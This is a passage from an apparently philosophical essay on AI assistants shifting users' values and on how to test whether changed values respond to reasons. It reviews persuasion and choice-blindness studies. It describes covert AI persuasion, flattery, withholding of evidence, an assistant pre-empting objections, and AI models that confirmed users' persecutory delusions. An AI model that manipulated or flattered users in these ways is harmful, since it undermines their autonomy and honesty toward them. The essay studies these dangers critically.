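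*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises later experiments with biased writing assistants, which support the same conclusion. Most participants were unaware of the influence, and warning them about it didn't help. The interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text. This last result matters most for reasons-responsiveness, because any arguments in the suggestions were the same in both cases. The extra effect must have come from something else, such as the experience of writing with the suggestions. One explanation is that people work out what they think partly from what they have just written. If so, part of the shift was not a response to reasons for the opinion, although the writers would probably have given some if asked.

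### From opinions to values

Most of this research measured opinions or beliefs, which can change while a person's values stay the same. For example, someone who is convinced by an AI that a tax will hurt poor families may stop supporting it because she still cares about those families.

Rahman and colleagues measured values directly. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. One dilemma, which resembles Helen's, was whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city when one's partner likes the city they live in now. After each dilemma, participants completed part of a standard questionnaire, which describes people who care about different things and asks how similar the participant is to each person. The researchers used the answers to compare the weight each participant gave to personal interests with the weight they gave to relations with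 others.

Before advising on the second dilemma, three quarters of the participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with those who read the summary, participants who talked to a model shifted towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change was a rise in "self-enhancement", roughly the importance of one's own success and status. The shift was in the same direction for all three models, and how much people liked or trusted the model didn't predict who shifted.

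By the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. A value has to be more stable than this, so the conversations probably changed which values people had in mind, not the values themselves. It's hard to say what part reasons played. The models may have dwelt on considerations of career and independence, or people may have thought about the dilemma for longer, since the conversations took nearly four minutes more than reading the summary. Even a brief shift can have lasting results, as it would if Helen answered an email about a directorship just after such a conversation and had to live with her answer after the effect wore off.

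Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report a more durable change. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager's decision to promote a relative who performed badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided morality. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above the midpoint, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

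Among the 26 people the chatbot pushed towards strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 about two weeks later. Among the 47 it pushed towards leniency and who came back for the second session, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the other acts didn't change. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings wasn't statistically significant. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate the same act again. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation.

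Teng and colleagues measured judgments about particular acts, although their title refers to moral values. Opinions about how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently than those judgments, whereas someone who had come to care more about fairness at work would probably also want to do more about the manager. Teng and colleagues also infer that people were unaware of the influence because people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is indirect evidence at best, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something without finding it any more convincing. The experiment also didn't separate the chatbot's arguments from its other ways of persuading, so we can't tell from it whether reasons were responsible for the changes.

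| Study | What it measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with political statements | One month later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with policy positions | Straight after the conversation |
| Costello and colleagues | Confidence in a conspiracy theory | Straight after the conversation |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinions in a post and in a survey | After the writing task |
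| Teng and colleagues | How immoral particular acts seemed | 14 to 16 days later |
| Rahman and colleagues | Relative importance of broad values | The next task in the same session |

None of these studies followed anyone's values for months. Rahman and colleagues mention a half-hour exercise, without a persuasive AI, that still had a detectable effect on people's values four weeks later. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, but describe their results in terms of wellbeing and mental health. So the slow, unnoticed drift that Buijsman and colleagues fear, and that Helen undergoes in variant C, is still a conjecture. The short experiments make it more plausible by showing that people can absorb a slant without noticing. But they could also mislead us about it. The one study that measured broad values found an effect that faded within the hour, and repeating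 such an effect every evening might produce either a lasting change or a series of temporary ones.

### Why asking people for their reasons isn't enough

Asking Helen why she holds her value may not show whether she holds it for good reasons, because people can give sensible reasons for views they never held.

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment of this kind. People looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. In 87 per cent of these rounds, the participant didn't notice at the time. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call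 this "choice blindness".

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the method to moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey on general moral principles and current moral dilemmas. The experimenters then used another magic trick to alter the survey so that, on two items, it showed participants holding the opposite of the view they had expressed. Participants were then given the chance to endorse and defend these answers. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one. Participants often argued coherently and unequivocally for the position they had just rejected.

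These results pose a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interviewer, who looks for an understandable pattern in a person's answers. A participant in Hall and colleagues' experiment could produce such a pattern for either side when asked. The interviewer would learn that the participant understands moral reasons, but not which of them, if any, led to the original answer. Similarly, Helen might speak movingly about her son whether she changed her mind because of him or because of six months of compliments.

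But we shouldn't conclude that people have no settled values. *Depolarizing American voters* reports two experiments in which researchers altered people's answers to political surveys. Participants corrected only 12 per cent of the changes in the first and 41 per cent in the second, possibly because the trick was more believable in the first. That experiment used pen and paper, and people don't expect answers on paper to change, so participants could reasonably infer that the answers were their own. The second used a procedure that made an error easier to suspect. If this explanation is right, people who accept an altered answer are partly responding to false evidence about themselves. People may also be harder to fool about commitments that shape their daily lives. Helen, for example, would surely be puzzled by a form that said she accepted the directorship.

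Asking people to defend their values can also change the values being measured. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people sometimes like an option more immediately after it has been swapped for the one they chose. Helen may likewise become more attached to her priorities if an interviewer asks her to defend them.

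Moody uses choice blindness to argue that people are easy to manipulate, but it more directly shows that people's reports of what persuaded them are weak evidence. The experiments on conspiracy theories are convincing because the effect shrank when Costello and colleagues removed the facts. Participants who changed their minds more also tended to mention facts and arguments when they wrote down what had persuaded them, but those reports alone would have proved little.

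### Checking whether someone would change their mind

A better check is to see what Helen does when the reasons change. This tests whether the value she now holds responds to reasons, so she could pass however she came by it. The simplest version is to offer her a strong reason against her new ranking and see whether she reconsiders. But she may change her mind just because she is agreeable, or keep it because the reason wasn't strong enough. Offering her strong and weak reasons on different occasions is more informative. If she gives serious thought to her mother's care but dismisses the offer of a nicer office, she is telling strong reasons from weak ones. If she wavers equally at both, she is probably responding to the pressure, and if nothing moves her, she may not be responding to reasons.

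Somebody has to decide which reasons count as strong. This is fairly easy for conspiracy theories, because the evidence is often clear, but for Helen's priorities it is safer to rely on her own standards. Before raising any reasons, one could ask her what would make her think again, or what she would advise a friend in her position, and then see whether she applies that standard to herself. If she had already said that a parent's unpaid care bills would be a good reason to take a job, she would find it harder to explain them away.

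The test should also vary the source of the reasons. A reminder about the cost of care could come from Helen's sister, a colleague, a leaflet or the assistant. Helen already knows what the care costs, so the source shouldn't matter much, though it is sensible to trust some people more than others about facts. If the point strikes her as important only when it comes from the assistant, she is responding more to the assistant's approval than to the reason. The users in Sharma and colleagues' severe category who trusted only the AI's ethical guidance might well fail in this way.

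One can also tell her how the assistant influenced her. Studies of such disclosure have had different results, but they tested different warnings. Costello and colleagues found that announcing the AI's persuasive aim made little difference, and the warnings about biased writing assistants failed, but Orchinik and Rand's warning about selective information roughly halved an AI's effect. Learning that someone may have withheld evidence is a reason to be less sure of what they told you, while a wish to change your mind doesn't make their evidence less sound. People who don't know which of their thoughts began as an assistant's suggestions also can't easily discount them.

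Being told that "the AI may have influenced you" therefore gives Helen almost no information she can use. She needs specifics, such as what the assistant left out in variant B or what it praised in variant C, and dismissing them would count against her. In variant A, hearing that the assistant presented both sides should leave her about as confident as before, and it would be a bad sign if *any* news about the assistant made her less confident.

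Then one should wait, preferably while Helen does without the assistant, and test her again. A shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found would be gone by the next day. Waiting also reveals whether she can find contrary reasons without help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false claims but gave them no lasting skill at spotting them. Buijsman and colleagues describe students whose feedback on each other's work grew shorter and more generic once they lost the AI tool that had been prompting them. Helen might likewise weigh objections well only when someone else supplies them. Whether the value lasts proves little by itself, though. Fred's phobia lasted ten years, and people can lose a well-founded opinion because they have forgotten the evidence for it.

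Nobody has yet run the whole procedure on people whose values changed while they were using an AI. Doing so would also be difficult in practice because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, reflecting on one's values can change them. Researchers can allow for this by comparing groups given strong reasons with groups given weak ones, which would show how responsive people are on average after months of talking to an assistant. Helen has no comparison group, so her result will always be a matter of judgment.

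An assistant could also spoil the test in advance. Suppose it had told Helen in the fourth month that her sister would soon bring up money, and that people who have sacrificed their own families for work need others to do the same. When her sister mentions the cost of their mother's care, Helen takes it as confirmation of the prediction. The objection makes her more confident, and she can explain coherently why it shouldn't count. Sharma and colleagues found a similar but much more extreme pattern among users who believed that others were persecuting them. The AI confirmed their suspicions, and the users built up accounts in which every new piece of evidence pointed to the plot. An assistant could have a comparable effect more gently by letting Helen practise answering weak versions of the case for her career, until the real case sounded like something she had already answered.

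Preparing someone for an objection can help them. A friend who warns you about a salesman's tricks is doing you a favour, because you can still recognise a good car. Preparation does harm when it leaves a person unable to tell a good objection from a poor one. To check whether this has happened to Helen, one can give her objections she hasn't rehearsed, from people the assistant never mentioned, and see whether she finds the strong ones harder to answer than the weak ones. If she gives the same answer to all of them, that suggests she can't tell them apart, even if the answer sounds sensible.
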